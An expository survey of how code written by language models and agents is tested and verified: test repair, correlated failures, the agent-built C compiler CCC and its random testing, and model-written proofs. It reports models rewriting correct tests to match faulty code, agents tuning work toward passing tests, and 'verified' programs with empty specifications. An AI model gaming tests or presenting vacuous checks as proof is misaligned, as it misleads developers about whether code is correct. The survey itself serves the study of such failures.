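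Repairing failed tests carries the same risk as deleting them. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 178 publications and found that feedback from compilers and test runs helps models produce tests that run, but its effect on the correctness of the expected answers varies. When a test fails because the program has a bug, a model can make the test pass by changing its expected answer. Haeri and Ghelichi built a system in which a model repaired its code and tests together, and report that such a system can rewrite a correct test to match faulty code. Their system produced correct programs 72% of the time, no better than a simpler method that wrote the tests from the request with a reminder about edge cases.

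If a test and a program both come from the same code, no amount of processing can determine which one is wrong. That requires another source of information, such as a specification, a person or an independent program.

### Expected answers from a specification

Haeri and Ghelichi tested how much a specification helps. For each of their eight main tasks, a model wrote a program from a short request. Another model then wrote tests without seeing the program. The researchers varied what this test writer received and judged the programs with their own hidden tests. Of the 30 faulty programs, the tests caught the following numbers:

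| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught (of 30) |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, and an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, and an instruction to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The request, and an instruction to write property-based tests | 28 |
| The full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 |

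Haeri and Ghelichi conclude that the content of the specification matters far more than its format or the number of tests. That seems right for these tasks, but they wrote most of the tasks themselves and designed them so that the request omitted rules that the hidden tests checked. The test writer with the full rules had information that neither the programmer nor the other test writers had. A team that has the full rules could also give them to the model that writes the code, which might prevent many of the faults.

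Property-based tests caught almost as many faults without the rules, but two of the 15 property-based suites rejected a correct program because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, which the specification allowed.

False alarms were more common with ordinary tests. On three tasks with less obvious rules, tests written from the request and the reminder about edge cases wrongly failed correct programs in 33% of checks, while tests written from the full rules never did. One task was to convert a positive number into a spreadsheet column name. The model wrote tests for it three times, and each time included one that expected an error for zero, which the specification didn't require. When the researchers used functions from Python's standard library as the reference, the false-alarm rate without the rules was 68%. Developers who see that many false alarms may well start deleting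 failed tests, with the consequences described above.

The method depends on the quality of the rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught six faulty programs instead of 30. When they kept the correct rule but added a wrong one under which the buggy behaviour was correct, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests had wrong expected answers. Even a correct rule can lead to a test that misses the fault. For a function that splits a list into pieces, one rule required the size of each piece to be at least 1. The model tested a size of 0, which already caused an error, but not −1, where the fault was.

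Hamidi and colleagues had much less success with a similar idea. They took the tests that triggered a fault, hid the faulty code from a model, and asked it to write new expected answers from the task description. For suites built for mutation score, average detection rose from about 2% to about 8%, and the best result for any model and set of tasks was 28.6%. The task descriptions most likely explain the difference. Haeri and Ghelichi supplied every rule explicitly, while Hamidi and colleagues used ordinary benchmark descriptions, which may not have specified the correct behaviour in the unusual cases where hard faults occur.

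Hamidi and colleagues also found, oddly, that detection didn't change at all for suites built for line or branch coverage. They attribute this to having changed only the expected answers, not the inputs. That explains why coverage stayed the same, but better expected answers should have improved detection in any suite whose inputs already triggered the fault. The 28.6% is therefore better read as the result of one procedure than as an upper limit on what specifications can achieve.

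In Shi and colleagues' study, asking GPT-5.4 to plan before writing tests raised the share of null cases it tried from 33% to 66%, but planning hardly helped Haeri and Ghelichi's test writer. Shi and colleagues counted the inputs their tests tried, while Haeri and Ghelichi counted the faults their tests caught, which also requires the right expected answer. Haeri and Ghelichi's test writer also couldn't see the code, so it had fewer clues about which inputs to try.

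### Why separately written programs share mistakes

Comparing two programs written from the same description would expose most faults if the programs' mistakes were independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote the same program in Pascal without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run with the others on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes this experiment and repeats it with coding agents.

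This can happen even when programmers don't copy from each other. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs, so if failures were spread at random over all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is one input in 200, or 50 times as often.

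Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 versions never failed. But at least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. In 121 pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, and many of these pairs differed in agent or language.

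Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle often contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them. If the given radius is 6, these versions wrongly answer that the points don't fit.

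Taking a majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per version to 131 per group of three, and Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. However, one version failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all the failures by single versions. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one version makes, but when two of the three versions had made the same geometric mistake, they outvoted the correct one.

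*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 contest-style problems and 12 models. The study selected problems of medium difficulty and removed programs that failed three basic tests. About 66% of the remaining pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and 72% did so on edge cases. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved 24% of the possible gain.

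The two studies measured success differently. A program that fails on thousands of inputs dominates Ron and colleagues' average but counts as just one wrong program in Nogueira and colleagues' results. Both found that nominal variety often did not produce different behaviour. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, varying the prompt made almost no difference, even when one prompt asked for unconventional solutions, and changing the programming language helped only a little. Combining different models, especially strong ones, helped most.

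Tests are also weaker when the same model writes both the tests and the code, because it can repeat its mistakes. For example, the wrong assumption that the circle through three points is always the smallest one around them can affect both the program and the expected answer. Hiding the program from the test writer prevents copying, but the model can still make the same assumption again. A model can repeat an unfounded assumption consistently, as in the three tests that required an error for column zero.

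### Disagreement as a warning

If two programs give different answers and only one answer can be right, at least one program is wrong. Valentin and colleagues used this to define a measure that needs no oracle. They ask a model for ten programs for the same task, generate 1,000 inputs, and compare two randomly chosen programs on each input. The model's *incoherence* on that task is the probability that two programs disagree on an input.

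Incoherence gives a lower limit on the error. Let E be the probability that a randomly chosen program is wrong on a random input. If each input has exactly one right answer, then whenever two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, which has probability at most E + E. Incoherence is therefore at most 2E. If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the average program must be wrong on at least 5%. This limit doesn't apply to a task that allows several answers, such as "return any shortest route", because two correct programs can disagree.

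Valentin and colleagues tried the method with 16 models, the newest from mid-2025, on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Among tasks where at least some output was wrong, the programs disagreed in 69% of cases on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, so the method missed about a third of the tasks with errors.

Agreement between the programs was only modest evidence of correctness. On MBPP, the average error was 30% over all tasks and 19% on tasks where the programs never disagreed. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 11% and 5%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the remaining error may come from vague descriptions or faulty reference solutions.

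More test inputs did little to close the gap. With GPT-4o, increasing them from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the detection rate on MBPP from 71% to 74%, while increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50 raised it from 72% to 81%. Detection also rose with the randomness of the model's choices, from 54% at the lowest setting to 81% at the highest. This suggests that most of the samples shared many of the missed errors. All ten programs came from the same model. Nogueira and colleagues found that different models' failures overlap less, so drawing the programs from several models would probably expose more of these errors. It would not have exposed all of the geometric mistakes in the missile program, which versions from different companies' models shared.

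## Case report: a C compiler written by agents against test suites

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that 16 coding agents had written a compiler for C, the language used for most operating systems. A compiler translates a program's text into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can *miscompile* a correct program, producing instructions that give wrong results, usually without warning. The agents worked almost entirely from tests, and engineers outside Anthropic later tried the compiler on programs that had not been used to develop it.

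### How tests and GCC steered the work

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes agents that each ran Claude Opus 4.6 in an endless loop, picking a task, changing the shared code and merging the work with the others'. Nobody supervised the programming, so Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He expected the agents to solve whatever problem the tests defined, even if it was the wrong one. He gathered existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks.

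While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder because it is one huge program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini then used GCC, a long-established C compiler that he treated as correct. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler, known as CCC. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files CCC had compiled. If it didn't, the script moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again. Each agent could then look for bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when CCC compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

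GCC helped the agents locate faults, but the pass criterion was still whether the kernel worked. A fault that let the kernel run but occasionally produced a wrong result could have gone undetected.

After two weeks and just under $20,000 in model charges, the agents had produced about 100,000 lines of code. CCC could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. For one of them, GCC compiles an early stage of start-up, because CCC's code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the project's documentation, lists 16 programs that pass their own test suites when compiled with CCC, including the database PostgreSQL, which passes all 237 of its regression tests. Claude wrote all of this documentation except one paragraph, in which a person advises against using the compiler because nobody has validated any of it for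 correctness. Carlini also warns that with autonomous agents it is easy to "see tests pass and assume the job is done".

### What 99% on the torture tests means

CCC passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler suites that Carlini tried, including GCC's "torture" tests. According to GCC's *C Language Testsuites*, these are code fragments that have historically broken easily. Some only have to compile, while others also have to run.

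The fragments cover places where compilers went wrong in the past, and a new compiler can go wrong elsewhere, so the figure isn't the probability that CCC compiles a new program correctly. GCC's developers also run each test at several optimisation levels, because some faults appear only when the compiler optimises heavily for speed. These extra runs add little for CCC, which does the same work at every level.

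The torture tests also barely check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. They disable warnings, and GCC keeps tests of invalid code in a separate directory. Building SQLite or PostgreSQL doesn't test rejection either, because their code is valid. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a compiler engineer tried CCC on examples of rarely used C features. It handled complex numbers and some fiddly rules about the scope of names, but failed to detect many errors that the C standard requires a compiler to report, such as arithmetic on a whole record or two declarations of the same name in the same place. The engineer attributes this to training data, because published code usually compiles. The tests seem at least as likely a cause. A ready-made test collection covers the standard's 80 clauses on such errors, and running it would have exposed the gap whatever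 the agents had learned in training.

### Random programs with one right answer

Regehr (2026) became curious about CCC after reading on the project's issue tracker that, in a trial, the compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 random C programs written by Csmith and 5 of 101 written by YARPGen. Both tools came from his research group. At a 14% failure rate, about 20 Csmith programs give a 95% chance of exposing at least one fault.

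A random program is useful for this purpose only if the C standard gives it a single meaning. The version of the standard that Csmith follows leaves 191 kinds of behaviour *undefined*, so a compiler may do anything with a program that, for example, adds 1 to the largest signed whole number. It allows several results for another 52 kinds. Two correct compilers can produce different results for a program that depends on either, and a tester would then report a bug that doesn't exist.

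*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) explains how Csmith avoids undefined behaviour in the random C programs it generates. Csmith starts with one function and fills it in from the top down. At each point it uses a table of probabilities to pick a random construct, such as a loop, an assignment or a call to another function, then fills in the parts of that construct the same way. It analyses each new piece of code and discards it if its behaviour could be undefined. Arithmetic that might overflow goes through small functions that check the numbers first. The finished program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables.

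Csmith can't predict the checksum, so the tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and looks for a checksum that differs. This method, called differential testing, would fail if the compilers made the same mistakes, as many versions of the missile program did. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for one of Csmith's programs. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs are in the internal stages that transform a program, and those stages differ greatly between compilers.

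*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a generator that writes programs without loops and calculates the value of every variable as it goes. It can therefore determine which way each condition will turn out and what the program must print. It also replaces any operation that would be undefined with a similar safe one. For instance, when x already holds the largest signed number, it writes x − 1 instead of x + 1. Its developers still preferred to compare the outputs of different compilers, because a tester usually has to shrink a failing program to a few lines, and a stored answer would have to change with every cut.

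Both tools had already found hundreds of bugs in compilers written by people. Every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. They also added random programs to the test suites of GCC and of LLVM, the other major open-source compiler project. Coverage hardly rose, even though such programs had exposed bugs that those suites missed. The random programs combined features in unusual ways, which line and branch coverage barely measure.

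### A division that went wrong

Regehr ran YARPGen against CCC in a loop and used a tool to shrink each program that CCC miscompiled. The heart of one shrunken program is a single division:

```c
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b = a / (long)3;
```

The rest of the program combines b with a 64-bit zero, which leaves its value unchanged, and prints the result as an unsigned 64-bit number.

On these machines, an "unsigned" variable has 32 bits and holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. An "int" also has 32 bits but holds numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A "long" has 64 bits and can be negative. When a program divides an unsigned number by a long, C requires the compiler to widen the unsigned number to 64 bits first, keeping its value. The program therefore divides 3,357,492,005 by 3, which gives 1,119,164,001 after C drops the remainder of 2. The result fits in an int, so the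 program must print 1119164001.

The compiler can make a mistake when it widens the number from 32 bits to 64. It has to fill the 32 new places with zeros if the number is unsigned, but with copies of the first bit if it is signed. The 32 bits that represent 3,357,492,005 begin with a 1, and a signed number that begins with a 1 is negative. The same bits read as signed mean 3,357,492,005 − 2³², or −937,475,291. If the compiler copies the 1, the program divides −937,475,291 by 3, gets −312,491,763 and prints 18446744073397059853.

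Regehr doesn't give the number that CCC's version printed or say which repair corrected it, so the actual mistake may have been a similar one. But the example helps explain how such a fault could go unnoticed through so many successful builds. For any number up to 2,147,483,647 the first bit is 0, so both ways of widening give the same result. The error appears only when a program puts a larger number into an unsigned variable and then uses it in the affected kind of calculation.

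### Eleven repairs and two clean nights

For each shrunken program, Regehr asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair CCC and add a regression test. CCC is written in Rust and Regehr isn't a Rust programmer, so he gave Codex only the failing program and two good compilers to compare with, GCC and LLVM. Codex went badly wrong once, when the shrinking tool had produced a program with undefined behaviour. Such a program has no correct output, so Regehr discarded the repair when he noticed the problem.

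After 11 repairs, YARPGen ran overnight and produced about 200,000 programs, none of which CCC miscompiled. Regehr then ran Csmith for another night, and CCC miscompiled none of the about 200,000 programs it produced.

By the 3/e rule, 200,000 passes without a failure put the failure rate below 1.5 in 100,000 for programs generated the same way. The Csmith result is more convincing because Regehr chose all the repairs from YARPGen's failures. Csmith therefore served as a hidden test, and the compiler had failed on about 14% of its programs before the repairs. If Codex had only patched the individual examples, Csmith would very probably have found other failures.

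For a rough comparison, Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through eleven versions of GCC released over about a decade, and those versions miscompiled between 5 and 43 programs per 100,000. The repaired CCC did better, but it also did much less. Most of the bugs that random testing finds in established compilers are in their *optimisers*, the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster, and CCC's achieves very little.

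Regehr describes the 11 bugs as mostly the mistakes of somebody who writes a C compiler without reading the standard carefully, and contrasts them with the optimiser bugs of mature compilers. Codex's summaries of the repairs support his description, since ten of the 11 bugs concern the width or sign of whole numbers. In one, CCC computed −8 as signed even where the standard calls for the unsigned result, 4,294,967,288. In another, it replaced a 64-bit shift with a 32-bit one without checking that the shift was short enough. In the one bug of a different kind, CCC merged a branch with an earlier comparison although instructions in between had changed the register, so the branch could depend on the wrong value. The contrast with optimiser bugs is less clear, because seven of the 11 were in stages meant to simplify or speed up the compiled program, though these stages made it little faster.

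The number of bugs is uncertain. In a later essay (26 March 2026), Regehr writes that CCC had 34 miscompilation bugs "within easy reach" after passing the torture tests. He doesn't explain in either essay why this number differs from 11. He may have counted faults separately even when one repair removed several, or he may have found more bugs after the first essay. If he found the additional bugs by running the same two tools on the repaired compiler, the clean nights were less reassuring than they seemed.

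The clean runs cover only part of C. Livinskii and colleagues observe that a generator can stop finding bugs because it can't generate the programs that would expose the rest. In 2011 Csmith's programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. CCC's documentation mentions two defects in features that neither tool tests: some arithmetic on complex numbers fails, and CCC ignores the keyword that makes it safe for several threads to share a variable. Regehr doesn't doubt that more bugs remain in such areas.

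### Regehr's executable oracles

In the later essay, Regehr uses CCC to argue that developers can't rely on agents to do well at anything important unless an *executable oracle* measures it. An executable oracle is any tool that can automatically judge some aspect of an agent's work. He says developers should add oracles until an agent has no freedom left to do the job badly. The simplest oracle is a single test case, and he considers even a large number of these weak. A program such as Csmith is stronger because it can generate a practically unlimited supply of test cases. Fuzzers, type checkers, formal verifiers and tools that measure speed are also oracles.

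Regehr's second example from CCC is the speed of compiled programs. Carlini had put one agent in charge of it, but the programs still ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisations turned off. In an independent trial, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC*, a set of database operations took 10.3 seconds when SQLite was compiled by GCC without optimisation and 2 hours 6 minutes when it was compiled by CCC. The CCC-compiled SQLite also passes SQLite's own tests, so it could be correct and still useless for this work. Regehr would have given the agents a count of the instructions each compiled program executes, with GCC's unoptimised code as the baseline. He expects this would have helped considerably, but says he is speculating.

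He states more firmly that CCC would not have had its miscompilation bugs if the agents had used Csmith and YARPGen from the start. This is likely, since an agent fixed every such bug that YARPGen exposed. But then Csmith could not have served as a hidden test, and testers would have needed a third tool.

### Whether the tests had shaped the compiler

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) is less optimistic about CCC's ability to handle new programs. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and its C compiler, Clang, read CCC's source code instead of fuzzing it. He was impressed that the agents had kept a coherent structure across such a large program, and compared CCC to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he thought several design choices suggested optimisation "toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions".

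Lattner gives three examples. The optimiser works partly by reading back the text of the processor instructions that CCC has just written, whereas other compilers use an internal representation designed for optimisation. The parser recovers badly from errors in the input and gets some unusual cases wrong. And CCC appears to include, in its own code, the declarations of standard functions that its tests need, instead of reading them from the operating system's *header files*. Lattner takes this last flaw as a sign that CCC won't generalise well beyond its test suite, and thinks that its list of reported bugs confirms this.

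The third example is open to question. CCC's documentation lists the Linux system headers among the things a user must install, which would make little sense if CCC never read them. Lattner also qualifies his claim with "appears". The documentation may be wrong, though, as its one human-written paragraph warns.

Regehr tested whether a compiler built this way might have been "irrevocably specialized for its initial testing environment", so that no modest repair could make it handle C in general. For the part of C that his tools generate, it was not. After 11 repairs, CCC gave what he calls "a reasonable impression of being correct". This counts against the broadest reading of Lattner's prediction, but not against his examples, because YARPGen's programs make almost no use of system headers and neither tool writes the invalid programs that would test error recovery. Clean runs also don't show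 whether the code will be easy to extend. Carlini had already found that new features and repairs frequently broke existing features, which fits Lattner's criticism of the design. Regehr didn't try to judge the quality of Codex's repairs beyond noting that they seemed to work.

### An HTML parser and a second compiler

Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* describes a smaller project of the same type. JustHTML is a Python program that parses web pages, including badly written ones, which the HTML standard has exact and complicated rules for handling. A developer had agents work on the parser using an existing public suite of thousands of tests. It passed fewer than 1% of them at first and eventually passed them all, while the reference parser with the same name as the suite passes 88%.

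The developer then measured coverage and found that the tests never executed large parts of the code. The developer reasoned that the tests covered everything important, so the agent could delete those parts, and one component shrank from 786 lines to 453. Deleting code raised coverage to 100% without any new tests. It would also have removed any code for situations missing from the suite. Worried about this, the developer had the agent write a fuzzer, which broke the parser. After repairs, the parser handled 3 million random pages without crashing. The fuzzer detected only crashes, a much weaker oracle than Csmith's or YARPGen's.

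A second compiler gave results closer to CCC's. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports tests of Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote for a small language using a small set of benchmark programs. Axon has proofs for its central stages, but they rely on a description of the processor that no proof covers. Rinard's tests ran random sequences of instructions on a real processor and compared the results with that description. In the first half hour, 82% of 8,200 sequences exposed a defect. An agent made five repairs, and the next 4,600 sequences all passed. The part of Axon that reads programs from text at first failed on all of nearly 14 million random programs, evidently because nobody had tested it against the part that writes them out. After four small repairs, 18 million more programs passed.

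Rinard looked for signs that the agent had tailored Axon to its benchmarks and found none, though he was assessing a compiler from his own project. In both compilers, a few common mistakes caused a large share of the failures, and fixes that an agent made using some random programs also worked on new ones. The bugs behind a high failure rate in random testing can therefore take fairly little work to fix.

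CCC shows that a program can pass 99% of a demanding suite, build an operating system and still fail on one random input in seven. We can't tell how often this happens from one compiler, or from three projects that people wrote about because they were striking. Compilers are also an unusually favourable case for repair by random testing. Rinard notes that researchers have studied them more intensively than most software, which may help agents reason about them. For C, the models had probably seen many other compilers in training, and an exacting standard defines what most programs must do. Other researchers had also spent years building the generators, and Regehr could check every result against two mature compilers, a reference that most new software lacks.

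## Experiments in which language models write the proofs

A program can be checked against a formal specification even when there is no trusted implementation to compare it with. Writing proofs by hand takes too much work for nearly all software, so several groups have tested whether language models can write them.

### A proof about a loop

The program below adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

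```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
    decreases n - i
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. Because n has no upper limit, the proof relies on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that i lies between 0 and n and that s equals i(i+1)/2. The verifier has to make four checks:

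- The invariant holds at the start. Both i and s are 0, the formula also gives 0, and the precondition rules out a negative n.
- Each round preserves it. If s is i(i+1)/2 before the round, the program adds i + 1, which gives (i+1)(i+2)/2. This is the same formula for the new value of i. The new i is at most n, because a round begins only if the old i was below n.
- It gives the result at the end. The loop stops when i is no longer below n. Since i is also at most n, it must equal n, so s is n(n+1)/2.
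- The loop finishes, because n − i gets smaller by 1 on each round and can't fall below 0.

These few lines of algebra cover every n from 0 upwards and don't require running the program. The precondition is necessary because, for n = −2, the loop never starts and the program returns 0, but the formula gives 1.

Finding the invariant is often the hard part. If the programmer leaves out the condition that i is at most n, the program is still correct, but the verifier rejects it. After the loop, the verifier can prove only that i is at least n, which isn't enough for the postcondition.

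Dafny's whole numbers have no size limit, so this proof doesn't cover overflow. Verus, a similar tool for Rust programs, also works with Rust's fixed-size numbers, and the programmer has to prove that no calculation goes outside their range. With signed 32-bit numbers, the same loop would also need the precondition that n is at most 65,535.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus turn an annotated program into logical conditions like the four above and pass them to a *solver*, which searches for values that would make a condition false. If the solver shows that none exist, the condition holds. The programmer writes the invariants and perhaps some hints, but doesn't have to do the algebra.

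Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are *proof assistants*. The user writes the steps of the proof, usually as short commands, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. In Lean, the summing program would normally be a function that calls itself, and the proof would go by induction, showing that the formula is right for 0 and that if it is right for n, it is right for n + 1. Lean can automate parts of such a proof, but the user generally has to write more than in Dafny.

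Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, argue that proof assistants nevertheless suit language models better, because they display what remains to be proved after each step, while a solver that fails gives little explanation. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, compared the two on a larger task. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 half an hour to write and verify an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor family. The agent finished in Rocq, producing 1,859 lines of verified code, but not in Dafny, which the researchers attribute to solver timeouts that gave it no useful feedback. One task is too few to show that Rocq is better in general, and the researchers don't claim that it is.

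### The first success rates

On small tasks, models at first did far better in Dafny and Verus, which use automated solvers, than in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues asked nine models to write programs with proofs. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model in each language succeeded on 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

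The three languages had different mixes of tasks, but the gap remains on the problems taken from Verina, the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, which exist in all three. On these, the combined rates were 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. They also point out that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof constantly, while their models were shown it only five times per task.

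Verina consists of 189 Lean tasks and scores programs, specifications and proofs separately. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model in 2025, wrote a correct program for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, but a valid proof for only 4.9%, with one attempt at each. The best specialised prover reached 11.2%, and up to 64 rounds of revision raised the rate to 20.1%.

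*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task on 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. The model had to write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It also had to write a program and prove that the program met the reference. The best methods completed all of this for one problem.

### Programs neither proved nor refuted

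In 2026 Amrollahi and colleagues used such tasks to measure how much of the code that passes its tests a model can also prove correct. The model received a formal specification and wrote a program in Lean. If the program compiled and passed the task's tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification. If all 50 failed, the model had another 50 attempts to prove the opposite, that the program gives a wrong answer for some permitted input. Every program therefore ended up in one of five groups:

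| Outcome | Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, neither proved nor refuted | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Total | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |

VeriBench is a second set of Lean tasks, which includes functions from Python's standard library and some security problems.

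On Verina, 142 of Claude's programs passed the tests, but the model could prove only 29 of them correct. Amrollahi and colleagues write that most of the other 113 are probably correct, and every one they inspected was. They call this an "evidence gap", meaning that the user has a program that is probably right but no proof either way.

The row of zeros is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may mean either that the programs were all correct or that the model was bad at finding counterexamples. To refute a program, the model had to guess a bad input and then prove in Lean that the input was permitted and the answer wrong. Ordinary property-based testing would have been an easier way to look for counterexamples. Lean has a tool for this, which Ye and colleagues had already used to check specifications. Running it on the 113 programs might have settled whether some of them were correct.

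### The same tasks with better tools

Later results suggest that the set-up of the experiment explains most of the undecided programs. In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tried GPT-5.4 on 423 Lean specifications from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, including all 189 from Verina. With five attempts, no reasoning before the answer and no tools, the model solved 24.6%. Yao then let it reason first, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library for theorems. It solved 60.3% within ten calls and 95.0% within fifty. On Verina alone it reached 96.3%. The ten-call run cost about 15 cents per task.

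GPT-5.4 eventually solved 54 of 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, but it had solved only 20 after twenty calls and 42 after thirty. A researcher who stopped at twenty calls would have concluded that two-thirds of these tasks were beyond the model.

Yao's model wrote the program and the proof together, so it could change the program to make the proof simpler. This made its task easier than the one Amrollahi and colleagues set, in which the program was already fixed. But Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, kept the two steps apart and also had high success rates. They ran three coding agents on CLEVER, one of them with Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that had left 113 programs undecided. The agents had search tools and could inspect the state of a proof as they worked. The agents wrote programs and proved them correct for 68% to 92% of the reference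 specifications that the audit found sound, and the Claude agent was near the top of that range.

Amrollahi and colleagues expected a stronger prover to shrink the undecided group on these tasks, but argued that harder software would enlarge it again. That is plausible, since the median program in Verina has nine lines. *P³* (2026) lists seven earlier benchmarks for verified code, mostly sets of small separate problems, and adds one that takes its tasks from real GitHub libraries. High scores on single functions show that the proof is no longer the main obstacle for small, well-specified functions, but they don't show that a model could verify a database.

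### Wrong specifications in a curated benchmark

Sosso and colleagues found a different obstacle in the benchmark's reference specifications. Under CLEVER's original rules, the best agent completed 59 of the 161 problems, and most of the failures came from the specifications rather than from an inability to find a proof. The agents judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every one of these findings when Sosso and colleagues sent them. For another 13 problems, the English description had a second reasonable reading that the reference didn't allow.

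Thakur and colleagues curated the problems by hand and said they aimed, among other things, to avoid specifications with vacuous solutions. If careful specialists can get half of 161 small specifications wrong, a developer who writes one quickly will probably do no better.

The agents found the errors by trying to prove their own specifications equivalent to the reference ones. When an agent couldn't, it looked for a case in which the two differed and checked that case against the English description. An earlier group had run property-based tests on the same specifications and flagged only 18. Attempting a proof can therefore be a good way to test a specification, even if the proof fails.

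A proof that two specifications are equivalent can still be misleading. If each contains a contradiction, no program can satisfy either one, so they are logically equivalent and pass the equivalence check.

### What "verified" leaves out

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, recommend asking three questions about any program that a model has "verified":

1. Did the verifier accept it?
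2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

They applied the first two to a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. But only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a rule in the separate specification. Results were similar on two larger sets of programming puzzles, where the verifier accepted more than 92% of programs and less than 3% of the accepted programs referred to the specification.

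Without a postcondition, the verifier still proves some useful things, such as that the program finishes, but nothing about whether the answer is right. In the paper's own tests, only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed the larger HumanEval test suite built by Liu, Xia and colleagues, so at least 355 of the 1,625 "verified" programs, more than one in five, failed it.

The method's prompt contained an example without a postcondition, and Claude followed it, so these figures don't show that Claude tends to write empty specifications. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate. They also caution that a program can have a meaningful postcondition that doesn't mention the separate specification, or can refer to a rule that is useless. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the rule called "MaxCorrect" requires only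 that the result isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

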